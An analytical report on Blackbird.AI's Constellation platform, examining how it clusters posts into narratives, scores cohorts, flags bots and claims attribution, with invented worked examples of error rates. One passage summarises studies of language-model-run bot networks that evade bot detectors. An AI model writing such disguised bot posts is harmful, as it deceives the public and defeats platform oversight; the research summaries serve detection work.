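# Blackbird.AI's Constellation platform and its methods for tracking online narratives

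## What Constellation is and what it is sold to do

Constellation is a software platform that collects social media posts, news stories and other online material about a client, groups it into storylines, and ranks them by the risk they pose to the client. Blackbird.AI, a New York company, sells it mainly to the communications and security departments of large companies, and also to national security agencies.

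The computer scientists Wasim Khaled and Naushad UzZaman started Blackbird.AI in 2017, according to the company's *Meet the Protectors of Narrative Integrity*. Khaled is chief executive and UzZaman is chief technology officer. In September 2021, VentureBeat gave the year as 2014 and the location as San Francisco, but TechCrunch's *Blackbird.AI grabs $10M to help brands counter disinformation*, published the same day, gave 2017 and New York.

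National security organisations were the first customers. Khaled said in an interview for Fortune's *How one company is unmasking the bad actors who use AI* (2024) that they made up about 15% of the work by February 2024. The public relations firm Weber Shandwick, a partner since 2021, is the most visible commercial user. Most other commercial users appear only as "Global Energy Company" or "Fortune 5 Company" beside a line of praise. Blackbird.AI's company page quotes the US Army as saying "The ONLY approach that works", but the Army's comment in the *BlackbirdAI Company Datasheet* (2024) is longer and weaker: "you have the only approach that could work". Neither version names a person or unit, or mentions a test.

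The sales case often opens with the claim that disinformation costs $78 billion a year. The figure comes from the University of Baltimore and CHEQ, a cybersecurity firm. The company's funding announcement, *Blackbird.AI Raises $10M Series A to Combat Disinformation* (2021), presents it as the cost to organisations and governments in 2020. The datasheet presents it as the annual loss to private firms and cites a news story from November 2019, which is too early to have measured costs in 2020. The figure is best read as a rough guess about the whole world economy. It doesn't measure what any one client stands to lose, or how much of that loss Constellation would prevent.

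### What counts as a narrative attack

Khaled's example of the problem in the Fortune interview is AB InBev, the brewer of Bud Light, which faced a boycott after running a social media promotion with a transgender influencer in 2023. He called this "a textbook narrative attack" that began with an ordinary marketing campaign and no disinformation. He put the loss at tens of billions of dollars within weeks (he said "market share", but presumably meant stock-market value). Asked whether people were deliberately driving such controversies, he said "Absolutely", and spoke of "fabricated virality". But he gave no measurement for the Bud Light case, and mentioned a bot network only as the sort of thing an analyst might find. The boycotters may have been mostly real customers who were angry, and a buyer would want a tool like this to be able to detect whether they were.

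Blackbird.AI's datasheet defines a narrative as "any assertion that shapes perception about a person, place or thing", which covers a large share of what people post. In the software, the word has a narrower meaning. There, a narrative is a cluster of related posts that the software treats as sharing one claim or storyline, with an AI-written title and summary.

"Narrative attack" has two conflicting definitions. In 2024, Khaled defined it as any assertion that can drive harm against a person, place or thing. *AI Information*, the company's official question-and-answer page, last updated in April 2026, defines it as "a coordinated attempt to manipulate perception". If customers discover that a product overheats and their complaints spread, that is a narrative attack on the manufacturer under Khaled's definition, but under the 2026 definition only if somebody is organising the complaints.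 The difference matters because "attack" implies an attacker, and a cluster of posts about the same subject isn't evidence of one.

"Narrative intelligence" is the trade name for tracking such claims and the accounts that spread them. Blackbird.AI's competitor Graphika also uses the term, and its *What Is Narrative Intelligence?* defines it in much the same way, as understanding how narratives emerge and spread, who drives them and which communities take part. Both firms contrast it with "social listening", the older practice of counting mentions of a brand and measuring whether their tone is friendly. If ten thousand posts mention a brewer in a day, a listening tool reports that total and the share that are negative. A narrative tool tries to split the posts into, for instance, a boycott call, a complaint about the beer and a running joke, and to show which communities spread each one and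 whether the accounts look automated. Graphika gives the example of a company facing a jump in criticism, where the volume alone doesn't show who is behind it or whether it is reaching anyone the company depends on.

Constellation measures the threat to a client, and falsehood is only one factor because an attack can be true. According to the datasheet, the company's Risk Index scores toxicity, polarization, automated networked activity, sexism, hate speech and manipulation, none of which tests whether a claim is true. *How Narrative Feed Turns Social Media Chaos Into Actionable Intelligence*, a post on the company's blog by UzZaman, Burkard, Duffield and colleagues, does include a disinformation check, but the system applies it at a later stage and only to narratives already given high priority. The post also describes corporate clients giving more weight to brand risk and negative sentiment.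 With settings like those, an accurate newspaper investigation of a client could well rank above a false rumour that nobody repeats. That is reasonable for a crisis team, which needs to know about both, but it means that a "high risk" narrative is not necessarily one that is probably false.

### How the product grew

Blackbird.AI's early work was disinformation analysis. VentureBeat describes one case from February 2020, when President Trump called concern about the coronavirus the Democrats' "new hoax" at a rally in South Carolina. Blackbird.AI detected what it took to be a coordinated campaign, "Dem Panic", that appeared to start during the speech, and it identified #QAnon, #MAGA and #Pelosi as hashtags with especially high manipulation. VentureBeat does not explain how the company measured manipulation.

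The first commercial version followed in November 2020, according to TechCrunch. When Blackbird.AI raised $10 million in September 2021, in a round led by Dorilton Ventures, it called itself a "Disinformation Intelligence Platform". Khaled told TechCrunch that the software combined its signals into something like a composite risk index, which clients could weight to suit themselves, and that the company could also supply human analysts. TechCrunch noted that the service did not attempt attribution, which means establishing who is behind a campaign.

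On 9 January 2023 the company relaunched the product and described itself as a leader in "narrative and risk intelligence". The announcement, *Next Generation of Constellation Platform Provides Unparalleled Narrative & Risk Comprehension* (2023), listed automated discovery of emerging narratives, maps of how they flow through networks, flags for bot-like accounts and detection of toxic language. The company raised another $20 million that June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Blackbird.AI raises $20M to help brands combat disinformation and false narratives* (2023). It released Narrative Feed, which continuously ranks narratives, in January 2024 and Compass, which comments on individual claims, in February. In January 2026 it announced another $28 million in funding, for a total of $58 million, in *Blackbird.AI's YoY Momentum Accelerates With 118% ARR Growth, 3X Customer Wins* (2026). The 118%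 refers to growth in annual recurring revenue, which the company has not disclosed.

Later in 2026, Blackbird.AI opened Constellation to other software. *Blackbird.AI Launches RAV3N Recon and Constellation API* announced an application programming interface (API) that lets a client's own programs fetch narratives, posts and account data. The announcement also promised access for AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect them to outside tools. A newer page, *Blackbird MCP*, gives priority to agents and calls the API a "secondary compatibility option".

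The company also advertised "state actor attribution" at the 2026 launch, a job it had not taken on in 2021. The launch announcement lists the main data that each part of the API returns, but the list has no attribution field. The closest item is cohort membership, which assigns an account to a like-minded community, and some cohorts are labelled as state-affiliated. If the company means this by attribution, it falls well short of showing that a government ran a campaign.

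The product line in 2026, mostly as Blackbird.AI sets it out in *Constellation AI-Driven Narrative Intelligence Platform*, consists of:

- the Constellation Dashboard, where analysts explore narratives and the accounts and communities around them;
- Narrative Feed, the ranked list, with a risk score for each narrative;
- Compass Context, which comments on a claim and attaches a label such as "Caution", and Compass Vision, which looks for AI-generated images and video;
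- the RAV3N Narrative Intelligence and Research Team, human analysts who write reports and work alongside clients;
- RAV3N Recon, which scans up to two years of one person's posts, for example those of an influencer a brand wants to hire;
- the API and the MCP connection;
- RAV3N Agent, an AI assistant inside Constellation, which the company sells together with a simulator of future narrative attacks in *RAV3N Agent*.

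AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, lists Constellation's smallest package at $54,800. It includes five users, five hours of analyst support a month and 500,000 "artifacts" a year, an artifact being one post, image or meme. A $75,000 package has the same five users and a million artifacts. The Strategic package, at $175,000, has ten users and five million artifacts, and a larger one goes up to 15 users and ten million artifacts. Blackbird.AI also offers custom pricing, so clients may not pay these list prices. A client on the smallest package has to choose which sources and search terms to use its 500,000 artifacts on, and Constellation can only find narratives in what the client chose to collect.

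### Three lists of five signals

Blackbird.AI has described Constellation as resting on five signals since at least 2021. The number has stayed the same and the signals have not.

VentureBeat defined each item in the 2021 set. Narrative meant dialogue on a common theme, and network meant the relationships between users and the concepts they share. Cohort meant the affiliations and shared beliefs of online communities. Manipulation meant "synthetically forced" dialogue or propaganda, and deception meant the deliberate spread of known disinformation such as hoaxes. The 2024 datasheet lists anomalous behaviour and influence in place of manipulation and deception. The current user documentation for the narrative screen, *Narrative Details*, describes a "Signal Bar" with five quite different entries.

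| Where | The five signals |
| --- | --- |
| VentureBeat, September 2021 | narrative, network, cohort, manipulation, deception |
| *BlackbirdAI Company Datasheet*, 2024 | narratives, networks, cohorts, anomalous, influence |
| *Narrative Details*, current screen | Volume, Bot Score, Anomalous, Reach, Growth Trend |

The product page still carries the 2024 set, in a different order, so two lists are in use at once. They cover different kinds of thing, because a narrative or a cohort is a grouping the software produces, while everything on the Signal Bar is a quantity: how many posts there are, how much bot-like activity they contain, how unusual the behaviour is, how many followers the authors have and how fast the narrative is growing.

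Deception is the most important 2021 signal missing from the Signal Bar. It was the only one defined by falsehood, and nothing on the bar replaces it. Compass Context, a separate comment below the bar, is the part of today's narrative screen that deals with the substance of a claim.

"Anomalous" is the only term shared by the 2024 list and the current screen, and its meaning seems to have narrowed. In the datasheet it covers inorganic behaviour and manipulation in general, and the company also counted bot-like activity as anomalous when it launched Narrative Feed. Bot-like activity now has its own bar on the screen, so Anomalous presumably measures what is left, though the documentation contains no formula for either. Reach resembles Influence but is less ambitious and much easier to check. It is estimated from follower data, whereas Influence was supposed to capture the impact of harmful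 actors and trusted voices.

A 2021 report of "high manipulation" around a hashtag and a 2026 report of a high Anomalous level use different scales, so they can't be read as a trend. Testimonials and case studies have the same limitation, since praise from 2021 was for a system with different signals. Before relying on one, a buyer should ask which version produced the result and how the company defined the signal at the time.

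### Where the method is documented

Most public information about Constellation is marketing material, including product pages, press releases and the datasheet. Press coverage relies heavily on interviews with Khaled. On its *AI Information* page, the company lists "high accuracy in detecting narrative attacks" among its credentials but gives no figure. The page also includes guidelines for AI assistants on which strengths and use cases to mention when people ask about Blackbird.AI. Anyone who asks a chatbot what Constellation does may therefore get the company's own marketing copy.

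The user documentation is more sober than the marketing and sometimes undercuts it. It is open to anyone, and the API reference, *Constellation*, links to ten pages of it, on subjects such as narratives, posts, authors and the search bar. These pages explain what the labels on the screen mean and how the company expects analysts to use them. The company answers "Yes" in *AI Information* to the question of whether narrative intelligence can predict future threats, but in *Narrative Details* it marks the forecasting feature as experimental and warns analysts not to rely on it as a definitive forecast. Where the documentation and the marketing conflict, the documentation is the better guide to what the software does. The API reference shows which data a client can extract, which helps in checking whether an advertised capability exists as a field. Neither the documentation nor the API reference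 contains error rates.

The closest thing to a technical paper is the blog post by UzZaman and colleagues. It describes the processing stages in order and names the general type of model used (transformers, the family behind today's language models). But it includes no test data or accuracy figures, so an outsider could not reproduce the system or work out how often it errs.

Web searches turn up no published patent and no research paper by the company describing the method. Blackbird.AI's home page, *Know the Narrative*, lists its patents as "3 full filing and 10 provisional", all of which are applications. In the United States, a provisional application only reserves a filing date for a year, and the patent office does not publish it. The three full filings may be in the patent registers under another name, since TrademarkDir's *SocialTrendly, Inc* lists the company's trademarks as belonging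 to SocialTrendly, Inc., of Rochester, New York. SiliconANGLE spells the name SocialTrendy, so a thorough search would need to cover both spellings.

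## How posts are grouped into narratives and accounts into cohorts

According to the API reference, *Constellation*, an analyst creates an empty project and fills it by running collection jobs, each of which pairs a data source with a query. For example, a brewer might pair X with its brand name, and Reddit with its brand name plus "boycott". The analyst can also schedule jobs to keep collecting new posts.

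These choices limit all the later analysis. If the brewer collects only posts that contain its name and "boycott", nearly every narrative in the project will be about a boycott, however small the boycott is. In *Blackbird MCP*, the company promises to find emerging claims "before a user knows the exact query to ask", but it can do this only for claims in posts that an earlier query collected.

Journalists face the same limit. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) published an account of reporters using Haystack, an AI tool, to study nationalism in Russia. They collected posts from a list of more than ten nationalist groups. Such a dataset can show what the groups talk about, but not how common their views are.

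Anyone reviewing a Constellation finding should therefore ask for the queries first. The API can list a project's saved pairs of source and query, with the number of jobs run from each. The list omits archived pairs by default, so the reviewer should request those too. The reviewer can then run a broader query, such as the brand name alone, to see what share of the whole conversation the finding represents.

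### From posts to clusters

Once a project contains posts, the Narrative Discovery Agent continuously scans them and sorts them into groups, each with an AI-written title and summary, according to Blackbird.AI's *Narrative List*. The company's public pages do not confirm which models or settings the company uses. *How Narrative Feed Turns Social Media Chaos Into Actionable Intelligence* mentions transformers, and *AI Information* adds only large language models. Neither page names a clustering algorithm or a threshold.

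Researchers usually group posts into narratives in three steps, and Constellation probably does something similar. A language model converts each post into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups vectors that lie close together. Finally, a generative model uses posts from each group to write a name for it.

*Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study that sorts fact-checked claims into disinformation narratives, uses a typical setup for the first two steps. The study made the vectors with a multilingual model from the AI company Cohere, compressed each one to five numbers and ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance. It clustered each combination of language and location separately to keep the groups coherent. Blackbird.AI advertises coverage of more than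 25 languages, but hasn't published whether it groups the English and Spanish versions of one rumour into the same narrative.

The number of narratives depends heavily on the settings. *Bridging the Narrative Divide*, a 2026 conference paper by Gerard, Hanley and colleagues, used an algorithm that starts a new cluster whenever a post is too unlike every existing one, with a cut-off typically around 0.65 on a standard measure of similarity between vectors. A stricter cut-off splits the same posts into more and smaller clusters. The brewer's boycott might be one narrative of 5,000 posts at a loose setting and a dozen small ones at a strict setting, none of them near the top of the list. A PhD student at the University of Sydney (2025) reduced over a million posts about the war in Ukraine to ten topics, whereas a Constellation project may contain thousands of narratives, and both figures depend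 partly on the settings.

Communalytic, an academic tool, offers three clustering algorithms, so users can check whether a group found with one still appears under a different one, according to the Social Media Lab's *Introducing the New Topic Analyzer in Communalytic* (2024). Blackbird.AI's documentation describes no such option.

Blackbird.AI's *Post Analysis* says a post's narrative field stays empty unless the software matches the post to a narrative "with sufficient confidence", but doesn't give the threshold. It is also unclear whether a post can have more than one narrative. UzZaman and colleagues say their system has the advantage that a post can belong to several, but the post record in the *Constellation* reference has room for only one narrative identifier. Perhaps the API returns only the best match. A client can check whether narratives share posts by adding up the post counts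 of all narratives in a project and comparing the total with the number of posts that have a narrative. If the total is larger, the software is counting some posts more than once, and the narratives' sizes can't be treated as separate shares of the conversation.

The software uses the clusters in two further ways. It lists "related narratives", which are those it classifies as semantically similar, and it assigns each narrative to one or more topic categories, which appear on the dashboard that *Project Overview* describes. Any mistake in the clustering carries over to both.

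### What a cluster can hide

A post can be in a cluster without making the claim in the cluster's title. *CART* (2026), a study of Greek-language debate about the Tempi train crash, gives some idea of how often this happens. It selected five clusters, with 10,229 paragraphs in all, that dealt with the crash or with broader themes likely to include it, and used a language model to extract a narrative statement from each paragraph that contained one. The share of paragraphs that yielded a statement was 95.25% in the most focused cluster and 77.63%, 66.67%, 18.26% and 7.63% in the other four. The two lowest figures come from the broad clusters, as one would expect. But a Constellation user sees only a title and a post count, and can't tell from those whether a cluster is focused or broad.

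Clusters can also merge opposed views. "Boycott this beer" and "Don't boycott this beer" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their vectors may well lie close together. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) sorted news passages into 146,212 stories. It treated differing stances within a story as common enough to need a separate step, which classed passages as for, against or neutral.

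*Fact-Checking with Contextual Narratives* (2025) presents the contrary view that clustering "naturally separates conflicting claims". But its system sorts evidence retrieved for a fact-check into just four groups, a much simpler task than sorting a social media feed. For Constellation, the pessimistic view looks safer, partly because one title in the company's own API sample covers users with "mixed feelings" about the event it describes.

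Reading a narrative's posts shows whether they support its title. The narrative screen shows the top posts by engagement, which may not be typical, so a random sample is better. If 10 posts out of 50 oppose the title, the true share is probably between 10% and 30%, and a report should not count all of the narrative's posts as support. A language model can help with larger samples. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026), a study of company reviews, includes a prompt that asks a model to check a topic for "opposing stances" and split it if it finds any. This is awkward to do through Constellation's API, which does not provide the text of X and Reddit posts. The client has to follow each post's link or read it in the dashboard.

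Clustering misses claims that only one person has made so far. *Anecdoctoring* excludes them on purpose, to concentrate on established narratives. But *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) found a long tail of labels that each came from a single claim. Clustering could not produce these labels, yet human annotators accepted them as disinformation narratives. This matters for Blackbird.AI, which sells early warning, because a rumour starts as one post with nothing to cluster with. In Constellation, such posts are presumably among those with an empty narrative field. An analyst who wants early warning should read some of the posts with an empty field, starting with those getting the most engagement.

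It is also unsafe to rely only on a second language model to check the first one's work. At the University of Sydney, a model's interpretations of clusters closely matched those of human reviewers. However, *From Repetition to Recognition* reports that models acting as judges performed differently from human validators. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, found that correlations between model and human labels on narrative tasks are typically low to moderate. Saying what a group of short posts is about is probably the easier task. Constellation's titles also state a claim, so the less encouraging results seem more relevant.

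### Finding a narrative in the list

By default, the list of narratives shows the largest first. To see the riskiest first, an analyst has to change the sort order to Risk Rating. Otherwise, in a project with thousands of narratives, a small but dangerous one could be far down the list.

Filters are also easy to misread, because a narrative stays in the list if any one of its posts matches. If an analyst filters for posts from Reddit and sees a narrative with 2,000 posts, only one of them may be from Reddit. The analyst can count the matching posts by opening the Posts page with the same filter and the narrative's ID.

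The quick search box searches only the AI-written titles and summaries. If customers are posting about a "recall" and the software has titled the narrative "Brewer pulls cans from shelves", a search for "recall" won't find it unless the summary contains that word. Searching the posts themselves avoids this problem.

### Cohort scores and where to cut them

Constellation also sorts accounts into cohorts, which the *BlackbirdAI Company Datasheet* describes as like-minded communities. It gives each account a numerical score for each label, and the sample query in the *Segment Bar User Guide* selects accounts that score at least 0.5. Blackbird.AI doesn't explain what the score measures. It could be a probability of membership or a point on an arbitrary scale.

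How accounts are grouped into cohorts can change a finding. In the following invented example, 1,000 accounts have posted in a narrative about the brewer, and some carry both labels.

| Accounts (invented figures) | Conservative activists | Country music fans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score from 0.5 up to 0.6 | 180 | 20 |
| Score of 0.6 or more | 240 | 330 |
| Cohort size with the cut at 0.5 | 420 | 350 |
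| Cohort size with the cut at 0.6 | 240 | 330 |

With the cut at 0.5, activists are the largest cohort, at 42% of the accounts. At 0.6 they fall to 24%, behind the music fans, because many accounts labelled activist score between 0.5 and 0.6. Before reporting that a cohort dominates a narrative, an analyst should rerun the query at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 to see whether it still does. Comparing the query's count at 0.5 with the dashboard's cohort chart would also show whether the chart uses that cut, which is undocumented.

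According to *Author Analysis*, Blackbird.AI assigns cohort labels based on each project's configuration, so an account may be a "conservative activist" in one project and have no label in another. An empty cohort field means only that none of the project's labels applied. An account can have several labels, so cohort sizes can add up to more than the number of accounts.

Audiense, another audience-analysis tool, discloses more about how it groups people. It clusters them either by their connections to each other, using the Louvain method to find densely linked communities, or by whether they follow similar accounts. It puts each person in only one cluster, and Constellation's approach of allowing several labels is more realistic. But unlike Audiense users, Constellation users don't know what kind of evidence a grouping is based on, whether an account's posts, its profile or the accounts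 it follows.

### Followers and the flow of information

For an individual account, the *Constellation* reference lists the cohorts of its followers and of the accounts it follows. In the dashboard, this breakdown is part of Actor Intelligence, a paid add-on that so far covers only X. Blackbird.AI also makes broader claims that its documentation does not describe in the same detail. According to the datasheet, networks "reveal information flow patterns between users", and the relaunch announcement, *Next Generation of Constellation Platform Provides Unparalleled Narrative & Risk Comprehension*, advertised "heatmapping of narrative flow".

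This is useful for judging who might see an account's posts. The user documentation also says that it reveals who is "actually consuming and engaging with" the content, but a list of followers can't show that, because many followers never see a given post and people who don't follow the account may share it. The documentation adds that the accounts someone follows are often a better guide to affiliation than what they post. That may be true of most people, but relying on it would misclassify a journalist or researcher who follows extremists to study them.

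Measuring flow requires knowing who posted what and when. Gerard and colleagues recorded which users first carried each narrative between Truth Social and X during the 2024 US presidential election. Just 0.33% of users, who accounted for 2.14% of the posts, were the first to carry nearly 70% of the narratives that crossed. The records show who came first but not who persuaded whom, since two people can pick up a story separately from the same television broadcast. A Constellation client could attempt a similar analysis, because post records include a timestamp, an author and the identifier of any parent post, but it would cover only the posts that the project's queries collected.

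### When one cohort dominates a narrative

Blackbird.AI advises analysts that a narrative dominated by a single cohort, particularly a state-affiliated or politically extreme one, may indicate coordinated amplification. But cohorts are by definition like-minded communities, so one would expect them to cluster around particular narratives even without coordination.

The tip is more useful when few ordinary narratives have a dominant cohort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has 100 narratives, of which 5 are coordinated, and that one cohort dominates 4 of those 5. If 57 of the 95 ordinary narratives also have a dominant cohort, then only 4 of the 61 dominated narratives are coordinated. That is under 7%, barely above the 5% rate among all narratives. If only 10 of the ordinary narratives have one, the figure rises to 4 in 14, or 29%. Blackbird.AI has published no such rates, but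 a client can at least count how many narratives in its own project have a dominant cohort. If most do, the tip is almost useless. The client should also compare the cohort's share of accounts in the narrative with its share in the whole project, because 75% in one narrative is unremarkable if the cohort has 70% everywhere.

The documentation has a similar tip for related narratives, which may point to a campaign if their cohorts overlap and their numbers are rising. A real product recall would produce the same pattern.

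Shared narratives can nevertheless help expose coordination. Gerard and colleagues tested this on ordinary accounts mixed with accounts that Twitter had identified as part of two state-backed operations, one Iranian and one Chinese. They linked users who took part in the same narratives, giving unusual narratives more weight than popular ones, and trained a classifier on the resulting network. On the Iranian data it scored an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linking users only by the similarity of their posts' text scored 0.52. When the researchers also accounted for users who repeatedly joined the same narratives at the same time, the AUC stayed at 0.94, but macro-F1, which balances missed accounts against false alarms, rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Timing also helped on the Chinese data, although the paper gives two different sets of final scores for it (0.85 and 0.83 for macro-F1,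 0.92 and 0.98 for AUC).

That is some support for the idea behind Blackbird.AI's tip, but the method used each account's pattern across many narratives and was trained on accounts whose status was already known. One cohort's share of one narrative is far cruder evidence. An analyst who suspects coordination would do better to look for the same accounts repeatedly posting within minutes of each other on largely unrelated subjects.

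## How accounts are flagged and narratives are scored for risk

Constellation can flag an account as bot-like, anomalous or toxic. Posts carry flags with the same names, but *Post Analysis* says the bot-like flag on a post describes the account that published it. Once the classifier has flagged an account as bot-like, all of its posts count as bot-like, regardless of content.

The API returns the bot-like flag as yes or no, so a client can't request only the accounts the classifier is surest about, as it can with cohort scores. There may be a number behind the flag, because post cards on the narrative screen show a "bot score indicator", but the API reference has no field for it. The flag also doesn't show whether an account is deceptive, since an automated account can be harmless, such as a feed that posts train delays, and paid people can run a deceptive campaign by typing posts by hand.

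The "Anomalous" flag is vaguer. *Author Analysis* describes it as a flag for "anomalous amplification or behavioral patterns" but doesn't define what counts as normal. The comparison could be with the account's own past, the rest of the project or the whole platform. Compared with its own past, the account of a singer who has just won an award would look unusual for good reasons. The flag gives an analyst a reason to look at an account, but the analyst can't tell a client what triggered it.

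The "toxic" flag describes an account's language. For each author, the API returns the highest toxicity score among the posts that match a query, so one toxic post out of 300 can determine the author's score. Blackbird.AI hasn't documented whether the flag uses that maximum. VentureBeat noted in 2021 that some researchers accuse Perspective, a toxicity tool from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, of treating hate and toxic speech unequally across groups of people. Blackbird.AI hasn't published which toxicity model it uses or how that model performs on different groups.

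Blackbird.AI sets the bot-like flag only for accounts that its models have both evaluated and flagged, so a blank field doesn't establish that an account is human. The models may have cleared the account or never evaluated it. The bot-like share therefore depends on which accounts are counted. If a project has 1,000 authors and the models evaluated 400 of them and flagged 40, the share is 4% of all authors but 10% of those evaluated. A client with API access can check whether the field is "false" for some accounts and empty for others. If it is, "false" presumably means evaluated and cleared.

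### Two classifiers

Constellation has two bot classifiers. The newer one comes with *Actor Intelligence*, the paid add-on for X, and gives a written reason for each verdict. The standard classifier handles accounts for which the add-on has no data.

If Constellation flags 12% of accounts on X as bot-like and 4% on Reddit, the gap could therefore come from the accounts, the classifiers or both. Similarly, a client that buys the add-on in June may see the bot share jump in July even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

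Blackbird.AI calls the add-on's verdict and the ordinary bot-like column complementary and advises analysts to use them together. But two classifiers from one company may well share training data and mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The documentation doesn't explain what to do when they disagree.

The written reason is more useful than a second yes or no because an analyst can check it. If the reason given is that an account posts around the clock, the analyst can look at the chart of its posting activity by hour. It is less clear whether the written reason is what led to the verdict. A language model can write a plausible explanation for a decision that has already been made, and Blackbird.AI doesn't disclose how it produces its explanations.

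### Counting authors or counting posts

The documentation defines a narrative's bot share in two ways. In *Narrative List*, the sort option "Bot-Like Post Density" ranks narratives by the percentage of authors, not posts, classified as bot-like. In *Narrative Details*, the Bot Score is the concentration of bot-like activity among posts.

In an invented example, a narrative has 100 posts by 20 authors, two of whom are bot-like and write 50 of the posts. The bot-like share is 10% by authors and 50% by posts. Both figures are correct, so a report could call the same narrative "mostly human" or "half bots" depending on which figure it used.

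The share of posts better measures how much of the visible conversation comes from flagged accounts, while the share of authors is better for judging how many people are really involved. Since the label may mean either, an analyst can calculate both from the Posts page. Filtering for the narrative's ID gives the total posts, total authors and bot-like authors, and adding the bot-like filter gives the number of posts from flagged accounts.

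### How often bot detectors are wrong

Blackbird.AI has published no error rates for either classifier, so the best guide is research on similar tools. The history isn't encouraging.

Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University, was for years a standard way for academics to estimate the number of bots on Twitter. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested it on 4,134 accounts in English and German, collecting scores over three months for accounts they already knew to be bots or people. The scores were imprecise, especially outside English, and varied enough over time to misclassify both bots and people, even with a cautious cut-off. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded that most social science studies using Botometer were unknowingly counting many people as bots and many bots as people.

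Bot-detection tools have achieved near-perfect results on benchmark datasets, the collections of labelled accounts that researchers use to compare them. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (2023), Chris Hays and colleagues found that very simple rules, using only a few facts about each account, did almost as well as the best tools on most of these datasets. Classifiers trained on some datasets also did poorly on others. The tools had largely learned how each dataset was put together rather than what separates bots from people. If Blackbird.AI ever offers an accuracy figure, readers will need to know which accounts it was measured on to interpret it.

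Language models have made bots harder to detect. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. Tools for recognising machine-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones, though the way the accounts interacted with each other did set them apart. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's stock refusals by mistake, so better-run networks may be harder to find. In *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues found that using a language model to disguise bots could cut the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. In *BotSim* (2025), Boyu Qiao and colleagues simulated a network of bots run by language models among real users, and found that detection methods that worked on older datasets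 did worse on these bots.

The models in those studies were weaker than the ones available in late 2026, so a post's wording is probably an even poorer clue now. An account's history can also mislead, because operators sometimes abruptly change an established account's identity and purpose.

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when bots are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of genuine accounts in a project with 10,000 accounts. These rates are hypothetical, and quite optimistic given the research above.

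| Bots in the project | Bots flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. In the middle row it is about 49%, so a flagged account is slightly more likely to be a person than a bot, and naming individual accounts as bots based on the flag alone would be reckless. The software flags 925 accounts, or 9.25%, when the true share of bots is 5%. In a project with no bots, it would still flag about 5%. A small flagged share is therefore weak evidence that a narrative contains any bots.

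### When high scores suggest coordination

In *Narrative Details*, Blackbird.AI tells analysts that an elevated Bot Score together with high Volume and Growth Trend is "a strong indicator of coordinated inauthentic behavior". That term usually refers to accounts that work together while hiding their identities or their coordination, but Grégoire (2021) points out in *The Impact Assessment* that it has never been clearly defined and that its meaning varies between platforms.

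The three signals overlap. In the invented narrative above, the two bot-like accounts raise the post-based Bot Score, and their 50 posts double the volume. If they only started posting this week, they raise growth as well. An analyst may take the three high bars for three separate pieces of evidence, but they show only that two accounts post a lot, and those accounts may be unrelated.

A product recall can also mislead here, because worried customers drive up volume and growth, and spam accounts often attach themselves to popular topics. Forty hired people who each post twice a day, however, might not raise any of the bars. Calling the combination a "strong indicator" is an overstatement, but it is a reasonable way to choose which narratives to read first.

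The advice resembles Khaled's claim to Mitra (2021), in *Thought Leaders in Artificial Intelligence*, that a story spreading "with great velocity" indicates a bot network or "some nefarious group". In one of his own examples, though, speed alone would not have separated the people who started a rumour from those who believed it. He said the false rumour that the furniture retailer Wayfair was trafficking children came out of QAnon groups, but then went viral because people were convinced and picked it up.

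Repeated joint action is better evidence of coordination. *Like a virus*, a 2020 study of 2.6 million coronavirus tweets and their 25.5 million retweets, found 5,752 accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same content within one second of each other. The repetition matters because the retweets averaged about 30 a second over ten days. At that rate, strangers will often share the same popular tweet at the same moment by chance, but they are much less likely to keep doing it. The rule misses accounts that wait a few seconds, but outsiders can understand and repeat it. According to VentureBeat's (2020) report, Blackbird.AI gave no such rule when it called 38% of the tweets in its own COVID-19 sample from that spring "inorganic".

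Constellation's Clusters view, on the Posts page, groups similar posts and counts them, which makes copied text easy to find. But supporters of a petition also copy text, so copying alone doesn't prove deceptive coordination.

### Location and attribution

*Actor Intelligence* shows both the location an account states and one that the software estimates from the account's language, content, posting patterns and other signals. The estimate requires a minimum number of posts, which Blackbird.AI doesn't specify. The API adds a "spoofing likelihood", which Blackbird.AI doesn't define, with four levels from Very Low to High.

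Blackbird.AI suggests treating a mismatch between the two locations as an early indicator of deception or coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A mismatch can have many innocent causes. People move and forget to update their profiles, or enter a joke location. A Russian speaker in Brooklyn who works nights may appear to be in Moscow based on their language and posting hours.

The documentation also advises comparing an account's posting hours with its stated location. This is sensible, but it isn't an independent check on the estimated location, since that estimate already uses posting patterns. Posting hours also indicate location only roughly. Moscow, Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi are all three hours ahead of UTC, the time standard used in the activity chart, so normal waking hours can't show which of these cities an account is in.

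Linking an account to a government takes much more than identifying its location. The full author record in the *Constellation* reference has no field for the "state actor attribution" that the company began advertising in 2026, or for the "coordination evidence" that *Blackbird.AI Launches RAV3N Recon and Constellation API* lists alongside it. *Blackbird MCP* also makes attribution available to AI agents, but keeps human review for "high-consequence decisions".

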